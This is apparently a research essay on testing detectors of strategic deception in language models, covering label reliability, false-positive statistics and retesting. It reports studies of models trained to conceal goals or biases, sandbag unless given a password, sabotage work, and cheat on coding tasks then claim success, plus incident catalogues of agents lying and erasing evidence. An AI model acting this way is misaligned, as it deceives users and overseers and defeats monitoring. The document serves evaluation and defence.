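
Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the examples they need to evaluate a detector of strategic deception, because labelling an example requires making claims about the model's beliefs and goals. Some apparent deception may be only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, reflex is the more likely explanation.

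One example is a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't detect. The model may have planned to hide its bias, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. The summaries would look the same either way, so a tester couldn't tell whether a deception detector's alert was correct.

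Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", then assured the President that the documents were safe. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the opening suggests that Gemini was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher, an answer it seldom gave for prompts from real products.

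A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but sincere. A tester who labelled it a lie would wrongly penalise a detector for not flagging it.

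Smith and colleagues treat a belief as something we attribute to a system because doing so helps us predict its behavior. If we know what an animal wants, we can often infer what it believes from its actions. A hungry dog that runs to a cupboard probably believes there is food inside. It is much less clear what a language model wants, and in a chat its only actions are the statements whose sincerity is in question. Agents that use other software give testers more evidence, because their actions may contradict their statements.

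Researchers at FAR.AI are more optimistic. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, they argue that a model needs an internal representation of the truth to keep up a consistent false story. They trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and to deny having this goal unless the user gave a password. Because the model confessed when given the password, they think it is reasonable to say that it "knows" its goal. The confession is some evidence of this, but it could be another trained reflex.

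Cooney and colleagues reply that a detector can be useful in an audit even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. The tester then only has to show that the model misbehaved. Such a detector would be enough for many customers, but it would not support a vendor's claim to detect deception. Smith and colleagues' objection still applies to that claim. They accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but nobody can check whether it does without reliable examples of strategic deception.

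### Accurate labels may not be enough

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that even if every label is correct, a probe may learn a property other than the intended one that fits the labels equally well. Researchers can use only statements whose truth they are sure of, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". Most true statements of this kind are also widely believed, easy to verify online and socially acceptable. A probe that recognised any of those properties would do well in the test. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on negated sentences, most did worse than chance.

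Testers can partly separate truth from popularity by including well-documented misconceptions. They can't separate truth from every such property. A statement like "a $15 minimum wage will increase unemployment" would be a good test of whether a probe tracks truth or agreement, but testers don't know whether to label it true or false.

Some researchers have tried to avoid labels by looking for a score that behaves like a probability, so that the scores of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann show that this condition doesn't single out truth. Let x be a statement and C the claim that people commonly believe it. Then

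Pr(x and C) + Pr(not x or not C) = 1

A score for "true and commonly believed" therefore passes the same check as a score for "true".

They also question whether an accurate probe reveals what the model believes. Imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts, because he doesn't act on them. Similarly, information in a model's activations counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of use in a model they had trained to assume that the user was a woman and to deny it. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model contradicted its denial by choosing feminine forms such as "allée".

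Levinstein and Herrmann argue that whether language models have beliefs is a question for experiments. Critics have argued that a system that only predicts the next word can't have beliefs, but Levinstein and Herrmann answer that keeping track of what is true may help a model predict words.

### Five sources of labels

Researchers label lies in five main ways, and role-play, error or a change of mind can make each of them wrong.

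| Source of the label | What it assumes | Role-play | Error | Change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to lie | The model knows the truth and means to mislead | It performs for a user who expects a false answer | It doesn't know the truth | The instruction leads it to accept the falsehood |
| A role | The character's falsehoods are the model's lies | The model is only acting | The model shares the character's mistake | The model adopts the character's view |
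| A correct answer elsewhere | The belief is the same in both conversations | The second conversation reads as fiction | The correct answer was a guess, or the wrong one a slip | The second prompt contains new information |
| An incentive to mislead | The incentive caused the false answer | The model recognises a test and plays along | A long or confusing prompt causes a mistake | The prompt makes the falsehood more plausible |
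| A human or model grader | The grader can recognise deception in the text | The grader takes fiction for a lie | The grader takes a mistake for a lie | The grader assumes the model still holds an earlier view |

Instructed lies are the easiest to produce. Cooney and colleagues tested them using only questions that the model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which removes most cases where the model didn't know the answer. They concede that some of their prompts, especially those involving role-play, may make the model sincerely adopt the false belief, so they use the test mainly to compare detectors. This is sensible, although wrong labels could still favour one detector over another.

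Von Klinski and colleagues judge every persona's answers against what the ordinary assistant says, so they don't have to decide whether a character can lie. They justify this on safety grounds, because a false medical claim can harm a reader whether or not the model was acting. To set this standard, they ask the assistant each question five times and keep the question only if the answers agree with the facts.

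A model can answer a repeated question correctly every time without knowing the answer. A model that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would get five out of five right about 3% of the time, and one that always said "yes" would pass on every question whose answer was yes. Testers can catch a model that always says "yes" by also asking the question in reverse, for example whether the Earth is flat as well as whether it is round. Ren and colleagues ask three direct questions, add two indirect ones if the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if the model's answers are inconsistent.

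Tests that give a model an incentive to lie come closer to the situations that worry customers. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that offer new evidence or are obviously fictional. They also avoid placeholder names such as "John Doe", which might reveal that the situation is a test. They define lying as requiring an intention to mislead, but they build this intention into the scenarios and don't check for it in each answer. They report that models often admit afterwards to having lied. This shows that a model can recognise that its answer contradicted its belief, but a model that was only playing a role would also admit that its answer was false.

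An early version of *Liars' Bench* shows how an incentive can produce the wrong label. The user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. A wrong letter counted as deception. But Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, so it was not hiding what it was doing. A later version of the benchmark changed these prompts.

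Graders also introduce errors. Ren and colleagues used a language model to work out what each answer claimed. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. If 14% of a test's labels were wrong, a perfect detector would appear only 86% accurate. Deciding why a model gave an answer is also much harder than deciding what the answer claims.

A grader who can read the model's written reasoning may find a plain statement that the model intends to mislead. Smith and colleagues accept such statements as good evidence with current models. But a grader who relied on them alone would label a deceptive response honest whenever the model hadn't written down its intent. A test based on those labels also couldn't show whether a detector responds to deception or only to the words models use when they plan it.

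### How security testers handle disputed labels

Security testers have faced a milder version of this problem with "potentially unwanted" software, such as a free program that installs other programs or pressures people into paying. Running such a program shows what it does but not whether that is acceptable. AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2016) puts these programs in a "gray" class, where the label depends on the programmer's intent and on what the user understands. It calls tests of them "very subjective" because opinions differ between vendors, customers and countries.

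AV-Comparatives leaves these programs out of its malware test, but AppEsteem, an American company, tests how security products handle them. Its *UwS Handling Certification Test Plan for 2025* (2025) uses published rules about how programs may behave and two public lists, one of programs that break the rules and one of programs AppEsteem has certified as clean. A security product passes if it allows fewer than 5% of the first list and blocks fewer than 5% of the second. Vendors can see the samples in advance and watch videos of the results.

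Vendors can appeal without charge if a sample is broken, or if AppEsteem ran the case badly or misread the result. They can also appeal if their own policy doesn't object to the behaviour in question, and AppEsteem then removes the sample from that vendor's score. This is fair to the vendor, but competing products may get scores on different samples. To limit this, AppEsteem certifies only products whose policies cover at least 90% of its most serious rules. It decides every appeal itself and discloses that it earns its money from software makers who want certificates.

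Testers of deception detectors could borrow the practice of publishing rules and hearing appeals. A vendor might argue, for example, that the model never knew about the heater's recall, and the tester could check by asking the model again in a new conversation. But the tester could not check a claim about what the model intended. AppEsteem's rules work because they describe what a program does, so rules for deception detectors would have to describe what a model says and does.

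### Claims that a tester can label today

One claim that meets this condition is "flags answers that contradict what the model reliably says when asked neutrally". To test it, the tester asks the chatbot about the heater in several wordings, each in a new conversation. If the chatbot consistently reports the recall, the tester gives it a sales role and asks again. The tester labels a denial as a positive case and an admission as a negative one. The tester leaves the case out if the sales prompt contains new information, such as a notice that the manufacturer has withdrawn the recall.

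The rules also have to cover fiction. Under von Klinski and colleagues' standard, the crooked salesman's denial is a positive case, but Natarajan and colleagues expect AI laboratories to want detectors that ignore harmless role-play. A tester can satisfy both by reporting results for fiction separately, as long as the rules define fiction before the test starts.

Testers could also label these claims without deciding what a model believes:

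- "flags false answers that the model gives after an instruction to lie", using the prompt and the facts
- "flags reports that contradict the record of what an agent did", using the agent's logs
- "flags answers when the model's written reasoning states a plan to mislead", using the reasoning, which a text-only monitor could also read

None of these claims covers misleading truths. The claim about neutral questions also misses any lie the model tells consistently. A chatbot that knew about the recall but denied it in every conversation would fail the first check, and the tester would drop the question, assuming the chatbot didn't know. Cooney and colleagues call this problem circular because proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies the tester can expose some other way.

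## What should a test measure, and how large must it be?

A tester who can reliably label some lies still has to decide which product to test, which cases to use and how many. No official standard settles these questions for deception detectors. The closest guidance is for testing language models themselves.

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. No final version had been found by early December. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This second guide mainly covers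 tests of what models can do, and leaves out adversarial tests of safeguards and tests of how models tend to behave. A tester of deception detectors can use its advice on planning, statistics and records, but has to work out the rest from AMTSO's draft, research and arithmetic.

| Step | What the tester does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Writes one sentence that a test could prove wrong | Official guidance asks for a precise definition of what a test measures; the choice of parts is inferred from research |
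| Freeze | Fixes the product, its threshold and the scoring before the test | Official guidance recommends fixing the method in advance; freezing the threshold comes from research |
| Cases | Runs lies and harmless cases that the vendor has not seen | Official guidance on separating tuning data from test data; AMTSO's draft on harmless cases |
| Baseline | Runs a text-only monitor on the same cases | Researchers' proposals |
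| Score | Reports detection at a low false positive rate, with margins of error | Official guidance on margins of error; the rate and the number of cases are inferred from the arithmetic of rare events |
| Retest | Repeats the test when the monitored model changes | AMTSO's draft on recording model versions; the rule for retesting is inferred from research |

### Writing the claim

"Detects deception" is too vague to fail a test. A vendor of a monitor for shop chatbots could instead claim:

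"When Qwen 3.6 27B works as a sales assistant, version 2.1 of the product at its default threshold flags at least 90% of answers that contradict what the model reliably says when asked neutrally. It flags fewer than 0.1% of other answers."

This claim states the target, the model, the setting, the threshold and both error rates. A buyer who uses another model, or who wants to catch misleading truths, can see that the claim doesn't cover that use. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, proposes a similar list for any monitor that reads activations, adding when the monitor takes its reading, the competing text-only monitor, and what counts as one case.

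A vendor may measure false positives per step of an agent's work, while the customer pays for someone to investigate each flagged task. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, a task has ten steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the errors always fall on the same tasks, the figure could be as low as 5%, and if no task has more than one, it could reach 50%. The rate per step doesn't determine the rate per task, so the tester has to measure the rate per task directly.

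### Freezing the product and hiding the cases

Since vendors must fit their probes to the monitored model before the test, it is probably fairest to give them all the same number of labelled examples and amount of time, roughly what a paying customer would get. The tester then records the version of everything that affects an alert: the probe's weights, the layer it reads, the rule that combines token scores, the threshold and the monitored model. If part of the product runs on the vendor's servers, the tester can repeat some early cases at the end and check that the scores match.

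The International Network recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the method before collecting data. It also recommends keeping the data used to adjust a test separate from the data used for the final result, and suggests, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for the first and 20–30% for the second. That split would work badly for a deception detector, because the final set has to be very large.

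Hidden test cases have an official precedent. In July NIST (2026) described a voluntary programme that tests AI models in an isolated environment, on data their developers haven't seen. A tester could likewise run the vendor's software on its own machines, with no connection to the vendor. If the product depends on the vendor's servers, this isn't possible, and the tester should assume the vendor has seen every case and not reuse any.

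The threshold should be set using harmless cases that are not in the test. Gao studied monitors that predict whether an AI agent will obey an instruction planted in material it reads, and set their thresholds to keep the false positive rate below 10%. On new cases, the rate was between 18.7% and 20%. For the main activation monitor, Gao calculated that chance alone would give a result this bad about once in 570 tests, so the new cases evidently differed from the ones used to set the threshold. A customer's traffic may differ too, so the tester should measure the false positive rate at the frozen threshold instead of accepting the vendor's intended rate.

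### When lies are rare

Suppose a company's chatbot has 1,000,000 interactions in a month, and 100 of them are deceptive. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% catches 95 of these. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest interactions. The company gets 10,094 alerts, of which about 0.9% are correct.

| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
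|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

At five minutes per alert, reviewers would spend about 840 hours a month reading the first detector's alerts and about 16 hours reading the last detector's. Catching more lies hardly helps, because even if the first detector caught all 100, its precision would still be only 1%.

The figure of 100 lies is an assumption, and nobody knows the true number for most chatbots. A buyer can try other values with the general formula, where π is the share of interactions that are deceptive, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate:

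precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

A test set usually contains a far higher share of bad cases than real traffic does, so precision measured on the test set is nearly meaningless for a buyer. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven evaluations of detectors that search records of agents' tool use for signs of an attack. In the test sets that mixed bad and harmless cases, between 16% and 86% of cases were bad, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the detectors they built had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one.

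A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the example, a random interaction has a 0.01% chance of being deceptive and a flagged one has a 0.9% chance, so the detector narrows the search about ninetyfold. If a second, more expensive monitor dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the true ones, about 46% of the remaining alerts would be correct. That calculation assumes the two monitors' errors are unrelated, but a piece of fiction that causes a false alert in one may well cause a false alert in the other. A vendor that relies on a second stage should therefore have both stages tested together.

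### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a lie and a harmless answer, but a customer whose model rarely lies cares almost entirely about the few harmless answers that the monitor scores highest.

A detector with a higher AUROC can catch fewer lies when false alarms must be rare. For example, if detector A scores 1% of harmless answers above every lie and the other 99% below every lie, its AUROC is 0.99. Yet catching even one lie requires a threshold so low that at least 1% of harmless answers trigger alerts. If detector B scores 95% of lies above every harmless answer and can't tell the other 5% from harmless answers, its AUROC is lower, at 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. But B can catch 95% of lies without false alarms, while A can't catch any.

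Real monitors show milder versions of this. In one of Gao's experiments, on predicting whether a model would refuse a request, a change in training lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But detection at a threshold meant for 10% false alarms rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and the actual false alarm rate fell. Gao made this comparison after seeing the test results, so it illustrates the conflict but doesn't prove that the new method is better. In the experiment with planted instructions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 bad cases at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms. Some of that contrast may arise because the AUROC was calculated on single attempts and the detection figure on groups of ten.

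The tester should report the share of lies caught at a fixed, low false positive rate, as well as both error rates at the product's default threshold. The right false positive rate depends on the customer. A company that has a million interactions a month and can read 300 alerts needs a rate of about 0.02%. Testers could publish results at 1%, 0.1% and, if they have enough harmless cases to measure it, 0.01%.

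### How many harmless cases?

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false positive rate well above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent harmless cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true rate of 0.1% and 1,000 cases, that chance is about 37%, so a clean result on 1,000 cases is weak evidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

For 95% confidence, the tester wants this chance to be at most 5%:

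(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.001, n is 2,995. When p is small, n is close to 3/p, which makes it easy to check a vendor's figures.

| Claimed limit on false positives | Harmless cases needed with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Gao uses the same formula to choose a threshold. Certifying even a 10% limit on the false positive rate takes 29 independent harmless cases, and one experiment had only 23. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alert. A careless report could have presented this as a false positive rate of zero.

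A good product would also often fail a test of the minimum size. Suppose a detector's true rate is 0.05%, half of what its vendor claims. In 2,995 cases it would still raise at least one false alarm about 78% of the time. One false alarm raises the number of cases needed to about 4,750, and two raise it to about 6,300. A tester can't keep adding cases until the result looks good, because each extra look gives the detector another chance to pass by luck. It is better to set a larger test size beforehand. With 19,500 harmless cases and a limit of 12 false alarms, the same detector would pass about four times in five, while one with a true rate of 0.1% would pass less than one time in twenty. The International Network recommends this kind of planning, which it calls power analysis, where possible.

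Harmless answers are easy to generate, but measuring very low false positive rates requires extremely accurate labels. If three of 3,000 answers labeled harmless are really lies, a perfect detector will appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1%. The tester can examine by hand every alert on an answer labeled harmless, using rules written before the test, and has to do the same for any monitor it compares.

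### How many lies?

The number of lies can be smaller because the true positive rate isn't close to zero. A detector that catches 95 of 100 lies has a true positive rate between about 89% and 98%, with 95% confidence. If it catches 380 of 400, the range narrows to about 92–97%. A few hundred lies are enough to tell a good detector from a mediocre one, but not to rank two good ones.

A test needs a few hundred examples of each kind of lie, because a combined score depends on the mix. In *AgentDecept*, a falsification probe caught 56.8% of bad cases at a 2% false positive rate. At the same rate, a detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation together caught 35.9%, even though most of the bad cases were falsification. A buyer worried about concealment can't learn much from either number. If a vendor claims to detect four kinds of lie, the test needs 1,600 examples, 400 of each, and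 the tester should publish four results instead of an average.

### Why near-duplicates count for less

The formula for harmless cases assumes that the cases are independent. A tester could produce 3,000 cases by writing 30 questions and having a language model reword each one 100 times. But if the detector's output depends only on a question's subject, it will be the same for all 100 versions, and the tester will in effect have run only 30 cases. Finding no false alarms in 30 cases supports an upper limit of about 9.5% on the false-alarm rate, almost a hundred times the 0.1% that 3,000 independent cases would support.

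Usually the versions are similar without being interchangeable. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between the results for two versions of the same question. With 3,000 cases, 100 versions each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 275. That would support a limit of roughly 1%.

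Running the same prompt repeatedly has the same weakness, though it does reduce the uncertainty caused by the model's varying answers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a larger margin of error because a different sample of questions might have given a different result, and repetition does not reduce that uncertainty. A buyer of a deception detector cares about the wider population, so after a handful of runs per case, the tester's money is better spent on new cases.

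Repeated runs show whether failures are predictable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports tests of 14 models with five runs of each task. It points out that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to correct than one that fails different tasks each time, even if their average scores are equal. Likewise, a detector that always misses one kind of lie is easier to correct than one that misses different kinds each time.

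Duplicates between the vendor's training data and the test are more harmful because they can make a detector seem better at recognising new cases than it is. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in a published test set also appeared in its official training set. Removing them changed the main results little in this case, but Gao had to check to find that out.

### Harmless cases that look like lies

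The informative harmless cases are those that resemble deception, such as a villain's lines in a story, an honest mistake, a polite refusal to reveal a trade secret, or a truthful answer that breaks the company's instructions. A detector can easily avoid false alarms on simpler cases, such as questions about opening hours. Abbasi and colleagues found that, with the same detector and threshold and attacks in 2% of sessions, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending only on the share of difficult harmless cases.

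The tester should sample ordinary traffic and difficult cases separately, because testing only one of them would not suit every customer. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary answers and 10% of fiction. If 1% of a customer's traffic is fiction, its overall false positive rate will be about 0.15%, three times the rate for ordinary answers. The fiction rate therefore matters to a publisher, but not to a company whose chatbot never writes fiction.

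### What do the activations add?

A vendor that charges for reading activations should have to show what its product adds to a text-only monitor. The tester needs to run a strong text-only monitor, the product, and the two together on the same cases, with thresholds set in the same way and at the same false positive rate. The text-only monitor should receive everything the customer could give it up to the moment the product takes its reading, including the system prompt, the agent's logs and any written reasoning.

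The gain can vary widely between tasks. In one of Gao's experiments, monitors had to recognise high-stakes conversations, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%. A simple text classifier caught 38%, a probe 50%, and the two together 64%. In the experiment with planted instructions, adding activations to the text-based monitor changed no decisions on the bad cases at the 10% threshold. Neither task involved deception, and a stronger text monitor might have done better on the first.

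Gao also argues that activations contain no additional information in the strict sense, which limits what a vendor can claim. The model computes them from the text it has received, using fixed weights, so anyone with the complete text and a copy of the model could compute them again. Their advantage is practical, because an outside text monitor doesn't have the weights and can't work out what the model would have answered under other circumstances.

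A second baseline could be a copy of the same model that reads the transcript afterwards. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) had models process a conversation again after paraphrasing it, packing it into a single message or adding a system prompt. They then trained monitors on the resulting activations to predict whether the model had given in to a user's hint or obeyed a planted instruction in the original conversation. Monitors that used the original activations beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. If the same holds for lies, a customer could get most of the benefit by checking transcripts later with a copy of the model, without installing anything in the live system. The original activations helped more on conversations where a paraphrase changed what the model did, so the tester should look at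 those separately.

If a probe first asks the model whether it lied, any gain over the baseline might come from the question itself. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this an "elicitation confounder". The tester can control for it by asking the same question in the baseline and using the model's written reply.

Finally, the test should include lies that the transcript doesn't reveal, since detecting these is the reason to buy such a product. Hollinsworth and colleagues produced some by asking a model a multiple-choice question ten times and keeping the question only if the answer was the same each time. They then gave the model a hint that led it to a different answer, and removed responses that mentioned the source of the hint. A text-only monitor could still notice a wrong answer if it can answer the question correctly itself, so the baseline has to run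 on these cases too. Some of the responses labeled as lies may also be sincere, because the hint may have changed what the model believed.

### Measuring delay

A detector that averages its scores over a whole answer can't raise an alert until the model has finished writing. If the chatbot displays each word as it comes, the customer will have read the lie by then. This delay may be acceptable for an audit but not for an agent about to transfer money, so AMTSO's draft recommends measuring delay relative to the operation the product protects. It suggests timing the same work with the product off, with it only monitoring, and with blocking switched on.

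Reading activations can be fast. Gao found that recording one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to a single request, while the model's own computation took about 26 milliseconds. That measurement excludes the probe, any follow-up question and the trip to a vendor's server. The tester should time the complete product and report the delay for the slowest 1% of alerts as well as for a typical alert, because an agent may act while an alert is delayed.

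### When the monitored model changes

Customers often change their models, for example by fine-tuning them (training them further on their own examples) or quantizing them (storing their weights less precisely to save money). In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small models, then measured the unchanged probes again after twelve kinds of model update.

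Quantization lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of the comparisons, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%, depending on the method. Across all the updates, large drops were most common for probes for personal data (57% of comparisons) and least common for probes that distinguish safe from unsafe requests (8%). None of the probes was for deception, so a tester can't tell in advance which of these a deception detector would resemble.

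Duan recommends that fine-tuning trigger a new check by default. A reasonable rule for a commercial test would require a full retest after fine-tuning or a change of model version, and a smaller test after quantization. The smaller test is also worth repeating on a schedule, because customers may not always know about an update and the International Network warns that providers can change how they run a model in ways that don't show up in average scores.

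Vendors may be able to repair a probe without new labelled examples. Duan did this by adjusting for the shift in activations, which restored all 111 probes in the repair experiment that needed it. But a repaired probe gives different alerts from the one the tester approved, so it needs a retest at its new threshold.

The retest can't reuse the old answers and labels. Fine-tuning may teach the shop's chatbot about a product recall that it didn't know of in March, and denying the recall in September would then be a lie rather than an honest mistake. The tester has to ask the updated model the neutral questions again before deciding which of its answers count as deceptive.

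## How could a tester emulate a deceptive model?

A tester of deception detectors needs a model that deceives on demand. Testers of endpoint detection and response (EDR) products similarly needed intruders, so MITRE re-enacted the documented behaviour of known attackers. Most parts of that exercise have a rough equivalent for language models.

| Part of an EDR test | Equivalent for a deception detector | Main difficulty |
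|---|---|---|
| A known group of attackers | A documented pattern of misbehaviour, such as agents that cheat on a task and hide it | Records are few and recent |
| The script for the intrusion | Scenarios that give a model the chance to misbehave in that way | The model may not take the chance |
| The testers who play the attacker | A model trained to misbehave in that way | Training may make the behaviour unusually easy or hard to detect |
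| The computer under attack | The same model | The tester can't change the attacker without changing the monitored system |

The comparison fails in the last row. MITRE can send a different intruder against the same computers without the vendor changing its product. A deception detector reads the activations of the deceptive model itself, so the vendor has to fit its probe to each new deceptive model. If the vendor received the model for fitting, it could study it before the test. The tester could avoid this by running the vendor's fitting software itself, on machines the vendor can't access.

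### Catalogues of misbehaviour

MITRE modelled its AI catalogue, *ATLAS* (2026), on ATT&CK, but it mostly treats the AI system as the victim. The description of each of its 16 tactics begins with something "the adversary" is doing, such as stealing passwords or gathering information about a company's AI. *ATLAS* calls AI agents "a valuable target" because they often have more permissions than ordinary users.

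MITRE and its partners have also begun to write emulation scenarios for AI. The first ones include prompt injection against companies' chatbots (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). These should be useful for testing AI firewalls, but they don't supply a model that lies on its own. The Stack reports that Google DeepMind has proposed an ATT&CK-style taxonomy of "rogue AI" tactics, as part of a roadmap that relies largely on forecasts.

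*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, is the closest thing to a catalogue of observed behaviour. It lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention, and scores each for overreach and deception. Deception includes lying to users, discouraging them from investigating and erasing evidence (METR, 2026). Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its traces from the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

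The list depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic's reports on its own models supplied 21 incidents, an OpenAI post supplied three, and METR's own tests supplied 18. These counts are weak evidence of whose models misbehave most, and METR can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or withheld.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more widely, analysing over 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold, while posts discussing the subject grew only 1.7-fold. But the 698 include cases where a model disobeyed openly, and some of the evidence is screenshots, which are easier to fake than shared links to a conversation.

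Neither collection is comparable to ATT&CK, which links techniques to groups that investigators have seen use them repeatedly. Both collections mostly contain single incidents, often with incomplete records, involving models that their makers may soon replace. The transcripts also contain no activations, and a tester can't recompute them for the many incidents that involve closed models. For those incidents, the tester has to reproduce the behaviour in an open model.

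METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests of agents, so cheating is a reasonable behaviour to start with. The tester could give a programming agent a problem it can't solve, along with a few examples of correct output. The agent can cheat by writing a program that just repeats those outputs. The tester then asks the agent whether the program works in general. If an agent that cheated says yes, the tester can check that answer against the record and see that it is false.

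### Training a model to misbehave

An ordinary model may cheat in this scenario too rarely for a test, so the tester can use a model organism trained to cheat. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 model organisms made from Llama 3.3 70B, which cover 14 behaviours. In one, the model writes a program that only repeats the expected outputs and presents it as a complete solution. The others include flattering the user, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests.

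The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations that had supposedly revealed it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them again to conceal the behaviour, using two methods, one of which also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching secrecy produced 56 models.

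Several of these behaviours are not deceptive in themselves. A model that flatters people isn't necessarily lying, but it may be lying when it denies that it flatters them. A tester of deception detectors would use the denials as positive cases.

### Confirming that the behaviour is there

Testers need to check that model organisms show the intended behaviour before using them in a test, just as they need to check malware samples. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and had another model score the answers. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

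Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", is harder to confirm because a wrong answer may just mean the model can't do better. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) solved this by training models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, which was a particular string or format. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list that also included a couch and four chairs, a model they called Cedar answered 8 without the password and 11, the correct number, with it.

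The password must contain no hint about the task, and it must raise the score on at least one task by ten percentage points or more, with a statistical test to rule out luck. Such a gain shows that the model had the ability all along, but not that it meant to hide it. Taylor and colleagues concede that their training may have produced a reflex.

The tester also needs to know how often the behaviour appears. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work. Two of these versions committed blatant sabotage in less than 1% of responses on programming data from ordinary users. At a rate of 1%, collecting 400 examples would take about 40,000 responses, so the tester should concentrate on situations that trigger the behaviour.

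A planted behaviour can also appear where it shouldn't. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. The quirks also appeared in an average of 0.14% of answers to unrelated prompts, and in 1% for the worst model. If a model trained to lie also lied in 0.14% of its answers to unrelated prompts, and the tester labelled all those answers honest, the lies a perfect detector caught would count as false positives. The detector would then fail a test of the claim that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. The tester therefore has to label each answer individually, not by the type of prompt.

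### Does planted deception look like the real thing?

The main objection to model organisms, which Anthropic raised about its models with a planted trigger, is that deception that arises in ordinary training may look different inside a model. At some layers of Anthropic's models, activations on coding questions varied more with whether the model was about to write insecure code than with any other single factor.

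*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports similar traces in 33 model organisms. The researchers ran each finetuned model and its original version on random web text and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. They then added a multiple of that average to the finetuned model's activations as it generated text. With this addition, a model that had learned a preference for cats offered a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

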